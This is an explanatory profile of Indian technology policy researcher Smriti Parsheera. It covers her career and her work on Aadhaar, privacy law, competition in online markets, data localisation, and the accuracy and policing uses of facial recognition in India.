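# Smriti Parsheera: career and work in Indian technology policy

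## Who is Smriti Parsheera, and how did she come to technology policy?

Smriti Parsheera is an Indian lawyer and public policy researcher who studies how governments regulate, build and use digital technology. She began in corporate law, moved into competition enforcement and financial law reform, and later led technology policy research at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute in New Delhi. Her writing covers competition in online markets, personal data, the accuracy of facial processing tools on Indian faces, and digital public infrastructure, meaning the shared identity and payment systems on which governments and firms build services. She also edited *Private and Controversial*, a 2023 book on public health and privacy in India.

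Most public information about Parsheera's career comes from short profiles that employers and conference organisers have posted. She probably supplied the text of many of them, so their agreement on a fact does not independently confirm it. Hardly any give dates, but the order of her positions is fairly clear, and the known history of the institutions narrows down some of the years.

### From corporate law to regulation

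Parsheera comes from Lahaul-Spiti, a remote Himalayan district in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, where she later did fieldwork on digital payments. She earned her law degree at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, the first of India's specialist national law universities. She then earned a master's degree in law at the University of Pennsylvania, with a certificate in law and business from its Wharton School. The profiles don't give dates for either degree, and it is unclear whether she went to Pennsylvania before or after her first job.

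That job was in corporate law. MyData's *Smriti Parsheera*, a speaker page for a conference on personal data, gives the fullest list of her early posts and places her in the mergers and acquisitions group of L&L Law Offices, a Delhi firm. Lawyers in such a group examine companies their clients want to buy and draft the sale contracts. Interledger Foundation's *Smriti Parsheera*, a 2025 profile, credited her with over 18 years of experience, so she must have started by about 2007.

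She next worked in the investigation unit of the Competition Commission of India and at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), though the order of the two is uncertain. The Competition Commission acts against cartels and firms that abuse a dominant position, and it reviews large mergers. When it finds a plausible case of wrongdoing, it orders investigators to gather evidence and report back before it decides. India's rules on cartels and dominance came into force only in May 2009, so Parsheera's casework almost certainly did not begin before then. UNDP advises governments on development and funds projects in poorer countries. She worked there in research, but the profiles do not specify the subjects.

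After these posts, Parsheera worked in the research secretariat of the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, a temporary expert body that the Indian government set up to review all of the country's financial laws. The commission sat from March 2011 to March 2013, so this stage of her career can be dated more precisely than any other before 2017. It proposed replacing dozens of overlapping statutes with a single code, and much of its report covers general questions of regulation: what powers a regulator should have, how it should make rules, and to whom it should answer. Its chairman, the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna, later led the committee that wrote India's first official draft of a comprehensive data protection law.

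### NIPFP and the CyberBRICS Project

NIPFP works mainly on taxation, public spending and economic policy, so technology was not an obvious subject for it. SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation in New Delhi, says Parsheera helped set up the institute's technology policy work and led it. The year she joined is uncertain, but she was leading the telecom and technology policy team by 2017, according to *Smriti Parsheera*, a profile published that year by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

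The same profile listed her other fields as competition policy, consumer protection, regulatory governance and financial sector reform, which still largely reflected her earlier posts. A second ITU profile from 2018, also titled *Smriti Parsheera*, listed privacy and data protection first, then net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Two short profiles are weak evidence that her focus changed, but the timing fits. In August 2017 the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy, and the government had just appointed Srikrishna's committee on data protection.

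Parsheera has since written that she worked closely with several government agencies and committees while at NIPFP. Her papers from these years covered online markets and the regulation of personal data, and she contributed to the book *Responsible AI: A Global Policy Framework*.

She was next affiliated with the CyberBRICS Project at FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro. The project compares digital policy in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, on the premise that most new internet users will come from Asia, Latin America and Africa. According to FGV Rio Law, the project's researchers map existing regulation, identify good practice and develop policy proposals. They cover cybersecurity (in which they include personal data), internet access and the digitisation of government. Its partners include the Centre for Internet and Society in India and universities in Moscow, Shanghai, Hong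 Kong and Cape Town.

Parsheera seems to have held fellowships at CyberBRICS and NIPFP at the same time, then left NIPFP in a year the profiles do not give. CyberBRICS's own profile, *Smriti Parsheera*, and CPDP's *Smriti Parsheera*, a speaker page for a data protection conference, both listed the two roles in the present tense. SFLC.in listed NIPFP as a past role while she was still at CyberBRICS.

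In *Research project*, a post from 2024, Parsheera wrote that she had been a research fellow with CyberBRICS "until last year", meaning 2023, but the Interledger Foundation's *Smriti Parsheera*, a speaker page from 2024, still listed her as a non-resident fellow. Her own dated statement is better evidence of when the fellowship ended. The speaker page may be based on an older biography, or she may have kept an honorary link after the research post ended.

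### Doctoral study and independent research

Parsheera was by then well into a doctorate at the School of Public Policy of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi. She was probably admitted in 2017, since her student number begins with that year and the doctorate appears in the ITU's 2018 profile but not in its 2017 one. In 2025 she was still completing it. IIT Delhi's notice of her oral examination, *Smriti Parsheera (Entry No: 2017PPZ8592)*, gives the date as July 8, 2026, and lists Ambuj Sagar and Subhashis Banerjee as internal supervisors and Renuka Sane as the external one. There is no public confirmation so far that the institute has awarded the degree.

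Meanwhile she had become a research ambassador of the Interledger Foundation, which promotes an open technical standard for sending money between different payment networks. Her project there, a study of digital and financial services in Lahaul-Spiti, began in April 2024. She reported on it in *Researching Financial Inclusion in the Global South* (Parsheera, 2025) in September 2025, as the ambassadorship was closing. She also helped the foundation plan a new research grant and its review of proposals. In June 2025 she joined its delegation to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting in Norway, where she organised a workshop on digital public infrastructure with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online.

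The 2024 speaker page also listed her as a board member of Point of View, an Indian organisation that looks at digital technology from a feminist perspective. It is unclear when she joined or whether she still serves. The 2025 profile described her as an independent researcher, and no later source lists a new institutional post. A more recent Interledger Foundation page, from after the Lahaul-Spiti project, adds artificial intelligence to her subjects.

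### Aadhaar

Her thesis is about Aadhaar, India's 12-digit national identity number, and much of her other work also starts from it. To get a number, a resident provides their name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs the system, compares the new record with every existing record to prevent anyone from getting two numbers. Later checks are simpler. A ration shop, for example, sends the UIDAI a person's number and a fresh fingerprint, and the UIDAI replies whether the print matches the record stored under that number.

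*Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (Raghunath, 2026) traces the idea of Aadhaar to a 2006 plan for a digital identity for families below the poverty line. The government created the UIDAI in 2009, and the agency began issuing Aadhaar numbers in September 2010. It had issued more than 1.44 billion by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure IMF says*. That total includes the numbers of people who have since died. In July 2025, Parsheera's home state became one of the first to use Aadhaar-based face recognition for food rations, according to SFLC.in's *Examining the legality of deploying facial recognition technologies in social welfare contexts*.

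The project ran for years without a law of its own, until Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. The government presented the Act as a money bill, which the upper house can delay briefly but cannot block. In *Aadhaar's Policy-making Processes*, Parsheera criticises the executive for enlarging its own power and the Supreme Court for what she calls "judicial inactivism". The dates lend some support to her criticism of the court. The first challenges to Aadhaar reached it in 2012, and by the time of its final ruling in 2018 the UIDAI had issued more than a billion numbers.

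In the thesis she asks how the idea for Aadhaar got onto the political agenda. She finds that it did not develop in the neat steps described in textbooks, from spotting a problem to evaluating the remedy. She instead uses the Multiple Streams Framework, which holds that a proposal moves forward when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics happen to coincide. India's tradition of central planning, trust in technical experts and supply of software talent all helped.

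A second theory, the Advocacy Coalition Framework, groups the participants in a dispute by their shared beliefs. Parsheera identifies a dominant coalition of the UIDAI's founding team, members of the executive, the World Bank and iSPIRT, a group from the Indian software industry. A challenger coalition, mostly from civil society, opposed it. The challengers did not stop Aadhaar, but she credits pressure from society with changes to its design. People can now use a substitute "virtual" number, lock their Aadhaar, or prove their identity offline. She argues that trying to anticipate such problems earlier would have burdened society less. She recommends a wider range of experts in the design of large systems, impact assessments with public participation, and stronger oversight of state bodies.

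### The right to privacy and the data protection law

Parsheera also argues that worries about Aadhaar led to both a constitutional right to privacy and a data protection law. The right is directly linked to a court challenge to Aadhaar by K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, and others. In 2015 the government responded that the Constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy. Two old Supreme Court decisions, from benches of eight and six judges, partly supported the government's position, so the court convened nine judges to settle the question.

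On August 24, 2017, the nine judges held unanimously in the Puttaswamy judgment that privacy is a fundamental right, though not an absolute one. Under the leading opinion, a measure that intrudes on privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim of the state, and be proportionate, meaning that it fits the aim and goes no further than the aim requires. Another judge, Sanjay Kishan Kaul, added a requirement for procedural safeguards against abuse. A government that wants to use facial recognition in public places, for example, must therefore show more than a good purpose.

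The 2017 judgment did not settle whether Aadhaar was legal. Five judges of the same court decided that in September 2018, in a ruling that also bears Puttaswamy's name and that Parsheera's thesis calls the 2018 verdict. They upheld, by four to one, the use of Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. They struck down its compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones, and the provision that had let private companies demand it under a contract. Parliament partly restored these uses in 2019, when it allowed banks and telecom companies to accept Aadhaar from customers who offer it voluntarily.

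The connection between Aadhaar and the data protection law is less direct. An official expert group had recommended a privacy law in 2012, and by 2018 the European Union's new data protection regulation was pushing many countries towards one. Still, the government appointed Srikrishna's committee while the privacy case was before the court. The committee published its report and draft bill in July 2018. The draft would have set up an independent regulator. It would have let state agencies process data for security purposes only under a law passed by Parliament, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate, in line with the Puttaswamy judgment.

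The government's version, the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019, was more lenient towards the state and would have let the central government exempt any of its agencies by written order. Srikrishna publicly criticised the change. A parliamentary committee spent two years on the bill and proposed dozens of amendments. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022.

A much shorter text became the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the 2023 Act). Organisations may process digital personal data with a person's consent, or without it for a list of "legitimate uses" that includes the delivery of state benefits. People gain rights to see, correct and erase their data. The Act sets up a Data Protection Board instead of the regulator planned in the 2018 draft. The central government appoints the Board's members, and the Board hears cases and imposes penalties but does not make rules.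 The government can also exempt state bodies from the Act entirely on grounds such as security and public order. The exemption clause, unlike the one in the 2018 draft, contains no proportionality test, although the courts can still apply the test from the Puttaswamy judgment.

The Act needed detailed rules to work, and the government issued them in November 2025, more than two years after Parliament passed it. The rules take effect in stages. The provisions on the Board applied at once, and those on consent managers, registered firms through which people can give and withdraw consent, were to follow in November 2026. The main duties of organisations, such as giving notice, securing data and reporting breaches, are scheduled to start in May 2027. Until then, companies that handle personal data must mainly follow the Information Technology Act, 2000, and a brief set of rules from 2011.

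## What has she argued about online markets and personal data?

Parsheera's main NIPFP papers date from 2017 and 2018, when India had a 2002 competition law but no general data protection law. She wrote all of them with co-authors.

### Discounts and market power

In *Competition Issues in India's Online Economy* (2017), Parsheera, Ajay Shah and Avirup Bose asked whether Indian law could deal with online companies that run large losses to win users. Shah was an economist at NIPFP, and Bose taught competition law at Jindal Global Law School. The three used company accounts, press reports and decisions of the Competition Commission, Parsheera's former employer.

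Their argument starts from network effects. A taxi app becomes more useful to passengers as more drivers join, and to drivers as more passengers join. At some point the market "tips", meaning that users move to the bigger network and a newcomer with a slightly better service can no longer win them over. A company can reach that size by offering a better product or by paying people to join. In the year to March 2015, the Indian taxi company Ola paid out about 2.5 rupees in incentives for every rupee it earned.

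The paper also estimates that Ola and Uber "burnt" over 130 billion rupees in India in two years. This figure is weaker because it rests on assumed fares, ride numbers and incentive rates, and seems to leave out the companies' commission, which was about 44 billion rupees on the same assumptions.

Under the Competition Act, the Commission first defines the market, then decides whether a company dominates it, and then whether the company abused its position. Online businesses make each step harder. The Commission classed Ola and Uber as radio taxis, which it treated as a separate market in Bengaluru but grouped with metered yellow taxis in Kolkata. It ordered an investigation of Ola in Bengaluru, where news reports gave the company a 69% share, but rejected complaints about Delhi and Kolkata because it did not trust the market research. It also reasoned that Uber could hardly be dominant while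 Ola competed with it so fiercely, which implies that two companies could drive out everyone else without either being dominant.

The last step concerns predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to get rid of competitors. The Commission usually measures cost by average variable cost, which covers only expenses that change with output. Many online businesses have very low variable costs, so they can charge very little without breaking the rule.

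Parsheera and colleagues recommend that the Commission also ask whether the company could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. American courts require this "recoupment" test, while European courts do not. If new competitors could easily enter the market, the company could not recover its losses, and customers would simply have had cheap rides. Strong network effects make recovery more likely.

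The test would also protect some companies that offer discounts. The Commission had earlier condemned the National Stock Exchange for charging nothing in one market, largely because its challenger was much smaller. Parsheera and her co-authors call this approach dangerous for innovation because it could make any well-funded company look guilty. Their evidence that taxi companies had begun to recover their losses is thin. Ola and Uber raised fares in late 2016 and early 2017, but the authors concede that the companies may have been reacting to the pending cases.

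They also wanted the Commission to look at investors who own shares in competing companies, since these investors gain little from a price war between them. When the online retailer Flipkart bought its competitor Myntra in 2014, for example, the investment funds Accel and Tiger Global reportedly held about 53% of Myntra and 40% of Flipkart.

They proposed strict deadlines and a settlement procedure, so that a company could change its conduct before the market tipped towards one company. In suitable cases, the Commission could order a dominant company to make its service work with its competitors' services. They left open whether India should follow the United States and prohibit attempts to monopolise a market, because such a rule might deter new companies.

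The main objection is that innovation will displace dominant technology companies anyway, and faster than any regulator could. The authors reply that Microsoft bundled products with its operating system for years until competition authorities stepped in. *Regulating Multi-Sided Platforms* (2018), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, likewise found the existing law ill-equipped. Renuka Sane, another of Parsheera's co-authors at NIPFP, was more cautious in an article for ThePrint. She supported updating the Competition Act but wanted it to specify when regulators should not intervene, because they know so little about these markets.

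The taxi cases never tested the recoupment idea. The Commission cleared Ola in 2017 because it did not find the company dominant. The Supreme Court let the Delhi investigation of Uber go ahead in 2019, but the Commission closed that case in 2021 because it did not find Uber dominant either.

In 2023, Parliament adopted the settlement proposal by amending the Competition Act to let companies under investigation offer commitments or settle. The amendment also brings large acquisitions under review based on the value of the deal. This helps with a gap the paper had noted, which was that young online companies were often too small by ordinary measures for the Commission to examine their sale. A government review committee had recommended both changes in 2019, so they cannot be credited to the paper alone. The amendment neither prohibited attempts to monopolise nor made recoupment part of the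 legal test.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, required payment wallets to be interoperable for fully verified accounts from 2022. Broader rules have taken longer. In 2021, India still had no comprehensive advance rules for online marketplaces (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021), and the government did not publish a draft bill with duties for the largest digital companies until March 2024.

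### Do people understand privacy policies?

The draft data protection law of 2018 relied heavily on consent, in which a company explains what it will do with people's data and they agree. In *Disclosures in privacy policies* (2018), Parsheera examined whether people understand the explanation, working with Sane and two researchers at NIPFP, Rishab Bailey and Faiza Rahman.

They first read the policies that Google, WhatsApp, Uber, Flipkart and the payments company Paytm had in force in March 2018. They measured readability with the Flesch score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for text with shorter sentences and words. Uber's policy scored 16, and Flipkart's, the easiest to read, scored 41. The *Harvard Law Review* scores in the low 30s. The Flesch score doesn't measure meaning, but they also found problems with the policies' contents. No company promised in its policy to tell users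 about a data breach, only Google's policy covered exporting data to another service, and only Google offered a version in an Indian language.

The team then gave each of 155 students at five institutions in and around New Delhi a randomly assigned policy and a quiz about it. The students were 19 to 25 years old, and a third were studying law. For each question they could answer yes, no, "policy does not specify" or "can't say". They averaged 5.3 out of 10, compared with about 3.3 for guessing among the first three answers. Law students did no better than the rest.

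Students scored higher where the policies were clear. About 76% knew whether the service could collect their device details, but only 37% knew whether it could share their profile with outsiders. Many also assumed protections that did not exist. About half of those who read Google's or Paytm's policy thought the company had to tell them about a breach.

The comparisons between companies are much less reliable. Uber's average of 5.9, the highest, comes from only 16 students. WhatsApp's average was the lowest at 4.6, but the team had accidentally left a question out of its quiz. The maximum score was therefore nine, and WhatsApp's readers did about as well proportionally as Flipkart's or Google's. The paper concludes that students did worst on long policies and on those that left most unspecified, but Uber's policy was the longest of the five.

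Some answers also counted as wrong only under the authors' interpretation of a policy. Most people who read Paytm's policy thought the company could pass customer details to a subsidiary. The authors marked this wrong because they counted a subsidiary as a "third party", although they admit that the policy is unclear on this.

Bailey and colleagues call their sample skewed and do not present it as typical of Indians or even of Indian students. They chose educated English speakers, reasoning that if this group struggled, others would probably do worse. The sample supports that modest conclusion, especially since the students read the text, which few users do. The study cannot show how much users would gain from better drafting, because no group read a clearer version. *Disclosures in Privacy Policies* (Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues, 2022), the law journal article that followed, still concluded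 that consent needs better-drafted and better-designed information.

The 2023 Act fills several of the gaps they found. Companies will have to write notices in plain language and offer them in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution. They will also have to report breaches, a commitment missing from all five policies. But the Act omits the right to export data that was in the 2018 draft, and it does not require companies to test their notices on users, which the paper had suggested they could do.

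### Should data stay in India?

In April 2018 the RBI ordered payment companies to store their transaction data only in India, except for the foreign part of cross-border payments. Three months later, the Srikrishna committee proposed that companies keep at least one copy of all personal data in the country, and that "critical" data never leave it. Bailey and Parsheera (2018), in *Data localisation in India*, examined the reasons for such rules and found most too weak to support a general requirement.

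The government's strongest reason was that Indian police and regulators often struggle to get evidence held by foreign companies, and requests through legal assistance treaties are slow. Bailey and Parsheera accept that the problem is real and that companies respond faster when their equipment and staff are in India. But much of the data is encrypted, so officials would still need the company's help to read it. Bailey and Parsheera prefer better treaties, a direct agreement with the United States, or a local copy of particular kinds of data where an agency can show it needs immediate access.

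A second reason for local storage was protection from foreign spying and data breaches. The authors answer that intelligence agencies also break into systems abroad, and that data security depends more on technical safeguards than on location. Local storage could even reduce privacy, because it makes data easier for Indian agencies to reach, and the 2018 draft put few limits on surveillance.

The government also expected economic benefits. Supporters spoke of "data colonisation" by foreign companies, as Bailey and Parsheera (2019) noted in a summary of the paper, and the Srikrishna committee hoped that local storage would help Indian artificial intelligence. Bailey and Parsheera pointed out that if Google stores Indian data in Mumbai, the data is still Google's, and Indian start-ups get no new access to it. They also doubted that data centres would create many jobs, since a billion-dollar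 Apple centre in North Carolina employed 50 people full-time, with another 250 in support. However, the rules may have helped construction, as Reddy, in *Why localise Data*, credits India's storage rules with raising demand for data centres.

Evidence on the costs of local storage was poor. One study put the loss to India at 0.8% of GDP, but that figure included the effects of other privacy duties, such as consent and breach notices. Another found that local storage could raise computing costs by 30 to 60% in some countries, but Google had funded it, and none of the cloud providers it covered had a data centre in India. Bailey and Parsheera mention these limits and do not treat cost as decisive. Their complaint about procedure is more persuasive. In 2013, after a reform commission on whose staff Parsheera had served, financial regulators agreed to publish drafts and weigh costs and benefits.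 But the RBI issued its order without consultation and never explained why its existing powers to demand data were not enough.

They concluded that India should not adopt sweeping storage rules yet, but should avoid trade agreements that would prevent it from doing so later. The government has ended up fairly close to this position. By October 2019, it reportedly wanted to soften the committee's proposal (Burman 2019, *Lost in the Data Localization Debate*), and the 2019 Bill limited the storage rules to sensitive and critical data. The 2023 Act allows transfers abroad except to countries the government restricts. In trade talks in 2019, India declined to join the Osaka declaration, which promoted free flows of data.

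The RBI kept its order in place, and in 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers until they complied. The data protection rules of November 2025 also let the government require certain major data holders to keep specified data in India, so broader restrictions could return without a new law.

### Open data from Aadhaar

Parsheera has also supported openness in some cases. In *Open data and digital identity*, Kak, Parsheera and Kotwal (2017) argued that the UIDAI and the organisations that use Aadhaar should publish more statistics. Amba Kak worked at the Mozilla Foundation, and Vinod Kotwal at India's Department of Telecommunications. The three examined the Aadhaar Act and the data the system produces, but did not analyse any dataset.

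The UIDAI published figures on enrolment and use, but almost nothing on failures. When a fingerprint check fails at a ration shop, a family may go without food, so researchers need failure rates to judge how many people the system excludes. A few months later, the UIDAI told the Supreme Court that about 12% of Aadhaar checks for government services failed.

But even data without names can identify people. The paper cites a finding that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans, and a report that Indian government websites had exposed the Aadhaar and bank account numbers of about 130 million people. Kak and colleagues therefore proposed publishing totals first and individual records later. A committee of officials, companies, independent experts and civil society groups would choose what to publish, and the UIDAI would write the duty into its contracts with users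 of the system.

The UIDAI does not appear to have set up such a committee. One of the paper's main examples, counting women among mobile users, relied on the Aadhaar checks that the government had ordered for every phone connection. Within a year, the 2018 Aadhaar ruling had ended that requirement.

### Public health and privacy

Parsheera turned from commercial data to health in *Private and Controversial*, a book she edited for HarperCollins in 2023. It is about how public health and privacy interact in India, a question the Covid-19 pandemic had made urgent. In May 2020 the government ordered employees to install Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app that used their location and Bluetooth signals, then softened the order later that month. No statute dealt specifically with the app, so its legal basis under the Puttaswamy judgment was open to doubt.

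The 2023 Act, passed the year the book came out, resolves part of the conflict in favour of public health. It allows organisations to use personal data without consent to provide treatment or health services during an epidemic or another public health threat.

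## What did she find and argue about facial recognition and AI?

Facial recognition software verifies or identifies a person by matching images of faces. It turns each photograph into a set of numbers, based on features such as the distance between the eyes, and compares the sets. Facial recognition is one part of facial processing, which also includes finding a face in an image and estimating traits such as age or gender.

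Parsheera took up the subject in 2019, after the National Crime Records Bureau, which keeps police data for the central government, sought bids for a national face-matching system. That year she wrote *Adoption and regulation of facial recognition technologies in India*, a paper for the IDFC Institute's Data Governance Network. She summarized it in an article in January 2020.

### Four uses of facial recognition

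In *Facial recognition technologies in India*, Parsheera (2020) sorted the technology's uses into four groups. Verification checks that people are who they claim to be, for example when a college marks attendance. Access control uses the same check to open a phone or an airport gate. Security and surveillance include police searches for suspects in a crowd. Commercial uses range from tagging friends in photographs to advertising screens that guess a viewer's age and gender.

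She expected the government to adopt face checks for welfare benefits even after the 2018 Aadhaar ruling limited their use by private companies. It did, including for food rations in her home state.

Parsheera was most worried about the use of facial recognition in policing. The Bureau wanted its system to identify criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies, and planned to draw on police records, passport records and "any other image database available with police / other entity". It later described a narrower project, but Parsheera expected the project to grow once the system existed. A revised tender ruled out any connection to street cameras, but Sinha (2024) points out in *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* that the tender also added images and videos from crime scenes as a source.

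The Bureau said it needed no legislation because the cabinet had approved the project. Sinha answers that cabinet approval is not a law, and the Puttaswamy judgment requires a law for an intrusion on privacy. Parsheera's 2019 paper had also concluded that the system failed the judgment's tests, partly because no statute authorised it.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Buyers of facial recognition usually hope for convenience, lower costs or better security. Parsheera argued that they rarely test openly for these benefits. People often don't know that a system is watching them, let alone what images it was trained on or how often it makes mistakes. She cited a man in Florida who was convicted of selling drugs after software listed him as a probable match. The software gave the match one star of confidence, and he could not find out who else was on the list.

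The evidence on accuracy was mixed. When the London police tried live facial recognition, outside researchers could confirm only 8 of 46 matches. In 2018 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs were nearly perfect, while others failed more than half the time in one scenario.

The harm from an error also depends on what the system is used for. A missed match can leave a family without its rations, while a wrong match in a police search can expose an innocent person to questioning. An operator can reduce wrong matches by requiring a closer match before the system raises an alert, but the system then misses more true matches.

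Parsheera's evidence of bias came mostly from the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress with those of arrested people. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress. She thought India would have similar problems, but had no measurements from India to show this. She also warned about practical problems, such as power cuts and poor connections in rural schools that use face checks for attendance.

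Her central claim is that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect system would let the police identify everyone at a march, and people who know this may stay at home. Better matching reduces mistaken arrests but makes tracking easier, so her argument still applies as the software improves. She therefore wanted each use assessed separately for whether it suits its purpose and is proportionate to it. Sinha's discussion of attendance systems shows how this might work. A school can record attendance with much less sensitive data, so face scans arguably fail the necessity requirement.

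This is a good reason not to use a system just because it scores well on accuracy. But she does not say in her article who should carry out the assessments, or how much benefit would justify a given intrusion.

### Police exemptions and the protest example

Parsheera wanted a data protection law in place before anyone adopted facial recognition, but thought the 2019 Bill would make police use easier. The Bill classed face data as sensitive and normally required explicit consent to process it, but exempted processing to prevent or investigate any offence or breach of law. The government had dropped the 2018 draft's proportionality test for such processing, along with its extra protection for victims and witnesses. The Bill also gave the government the power to exempt entire agencies.

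She illustrated the danger with the example of a peaceful protest. If officials ban gatherings under Section 144 of the criminal procedure code then in force, anyone who protests breaks the order, so the police can say they are investigating a breach of law and use the exemption to scan the crowd. They can also obtain student cards, driving licences and passport records for comparison under their general power to demand documents. Each step relies on an ordinary legal power, but together they let the police identify people who only attended the protest.

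Parsheera accepted that such a search would still fail the tests in the Puttaswamy judgment. But she objected that under the Bill the police would no longer have a statutory duty to show that each use was proportionate, so protesters would have to go to court to prove that it was not.

The 2023 Act keeps both kinds of exemption. Most of its duties, and people's rights over their data, do not apply when the police process data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The police must still take reasonable steps to keep the data secure. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had advised against exempting law enforcement agencies as a whole.

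### The case for police use

Delhi's search for missing children is the best-known example in favour of facial recognition. In April 2018 the Delhi High Court ordered the police to use the technology in this search. The police compared photographs of missing children with those of more than 45,000 children living in children's homes, and reportedly identified close to 3,000. Parsheera called this a positive outcome, but asked whether the police would keep the other children's data and use it later in criminal cases.

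The figure is hard to reconcile with the 2% accuracy that the police reported to the same court for their software in 2018. DFRLab's *The global AI industry is intensifying mass surveillance in India* (2020) gives 1% for 2019 and adds that the system could not tell boys from girls. Both sets of figures could be true if officers sifted through many wrong suggestions to find the right child. The software's contribution to the success cannot be determined without knowing how the police calculated accuracy.

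In 2019, when San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition, N. S. Ramnath gave two more reasons for India's interest in the technology in his Founding Fuel column *Is banning facial recognition the right option for India too?* A police database listed over 75,000 unidentified dead people, and India has few police officers for its population. Ramnath thought a debate between "embrace" and "ban" would leave out options such as a temporary halt or regulation.

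Parsheera did not call for a complete ban in her article either. The European Union's AI Act has since prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims of abduction or trafficking, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police generally need advance approval for these uses.

Delhi's police soon used facial recognition for more than finding missing children. Marda (2020), in *From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us*, described how they had extended it to peaceful protests. Two months later, the home minister told parliament that the government had used it to find people involved in riots in Delhi, according to Nachiappan (2020), in *AI and Facial Recognition in India*. Parsheera's worry that a narrow use would expand was well founded, at least in Delhi.

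### Police use in 2026

A dispute similar to her protest example reached the Supreme Court in 2026. In June and July, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site, after the authorities cancelled the results of a medical entrance exam over a suspected leak. *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes drones, a surveillance tower and a police van with eight cameras that compared faces with police databases in real time. The police also placed facial recognition units at the entrances and exits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026).

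A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of parliament, petitioned the Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until parliament passes a law on it. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports his allegations that the police linked protesters' face data to permanent criminal databases and admitted, in reply to an information request, that they had done no privacy impact assessment. He also asked that the authorities disclose their databases and suppliers, and let people see their data and request its deletion.

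The police deny conducting indiscriminate surveillance. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that they told the court the system looks only for people with records for serious offences and does not create profiles of everyone else. They said it identified 2,873 such people between July 20 and July 26, including 92 linked to more than ten cases each. They called its use a proportionate way to keep order and prevent crime.

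Even on this account, the cameras had to scan every face they could detect, because software cannot rule out a match without comparing the face with the watchlist. The police answer addresses what they keep, but not whether the scan itself intrudes on privacy. Roy's report also refers to people "booked" or accused, so a criminal record here need not mean a conviction.

The police figures also do not show how many matches were wrong. In *Surveillance without statute*, an opinion column for Bar and Bench, the law graduate Akshat Singh writes that the Delhi police treat a similarity score above 80% as a positive identification. The score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 80% does not mean the match has an 80% chance of being right. In a large crowd, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. If cameras scanned 100,000 people who were not on the list and wrongly matched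 1% of them, they would flag 1,000 people.

On November 3, the Supreme Court issued notice on a challenge to facial surveillance at protest sites, formally asking the other side to respond. Jain (2026) reports in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked how much privacy people can reasonably expect in a public place. The answer could decide whether the tests in the Puttaswamy judgment apply to the scan itself or only to what the police do with the results.

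Data protection law offers little help for now, since the main duties in the 2023 Act are not yet in force and the older rules cover only companies. Kava and Karunakaran note in *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny* that India also has no dedicated law on facial recognition.

The police are still buying facial recognition equipment. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the Delhi force plans riot vans with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras. According to *Mumbai CCTV network to get AI upgrade with facial recognition* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Mumbai is adding facial recognition to its street cameras in a project worth about 21 billion rupees, due by February 2027.

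### How well did the tools work on Indian faces?

Parsheera's early work relied on foreign studies of bias, so she and Gaurav Jain, another technology policy researcher, set out to measure errors on Indian faces. They presented a first version of the study at a computer vision workshop in 2021. In the full paper that December, *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (Jain and Parsheera, 2021), they tested Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition, the Chinese tool Face++, and FaceX, from a Bengaluru company.

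They used photographs that election candidates had submitted to the Election Commission between May 2019 and November 2020. Removing duplicates and faulty records left 32,184 people from every state and territory. The researchers compared each tool's answer with the age and gender the candidate had declared. They did not seek consent, reasoning that candidates had chosen public life and that the Commission published the photographs for public scrutiny. To limit misuse, they released their code and results but not the images.

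The first test was whether each tool could find the face in a photograph. Amazon's tool failed on 0.05% of the photographs, or about 16 people. Microsoft's failed on 3.17%, or about 1,020 people, and FaceX's failed on 865 people. Most of the photographs were front-facing portraits against a plain background, so these tools would probably do worse on people walking past a street camera.

The tools had more trouble identifying gender, especially for women. Face++ classified 14.68% of women as men but made almost no mistakes with men. FaceX's error rate was about nine percentage points higher for women than for men, and Amazon's about two points higher. Jain told Scroll.in that they had expected FaceX to do better because it probably had Indian customers (*Facial recognition technology isn’t wholly accurate at reading Indian faces, find researchers*).

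The rate for Face++ counts only women whose faces the tool had already found:

$$
\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{women classified as men}}{\text{women whose faces the tool detected}}
$$

The dataset contained 3,524 women, so Face++'s 14.68% error rate for women would mean about 517 mistakes if it had detected every woman's face. The true number may be slightly lower, because the rate excludes women whose faces the tool failed to detect. An average for both sexes would hide most of the problem. The data also included 28,646 men, with hardly any errors among them, so 517 mistakes would amount to an overall error rate of only 1.6%.

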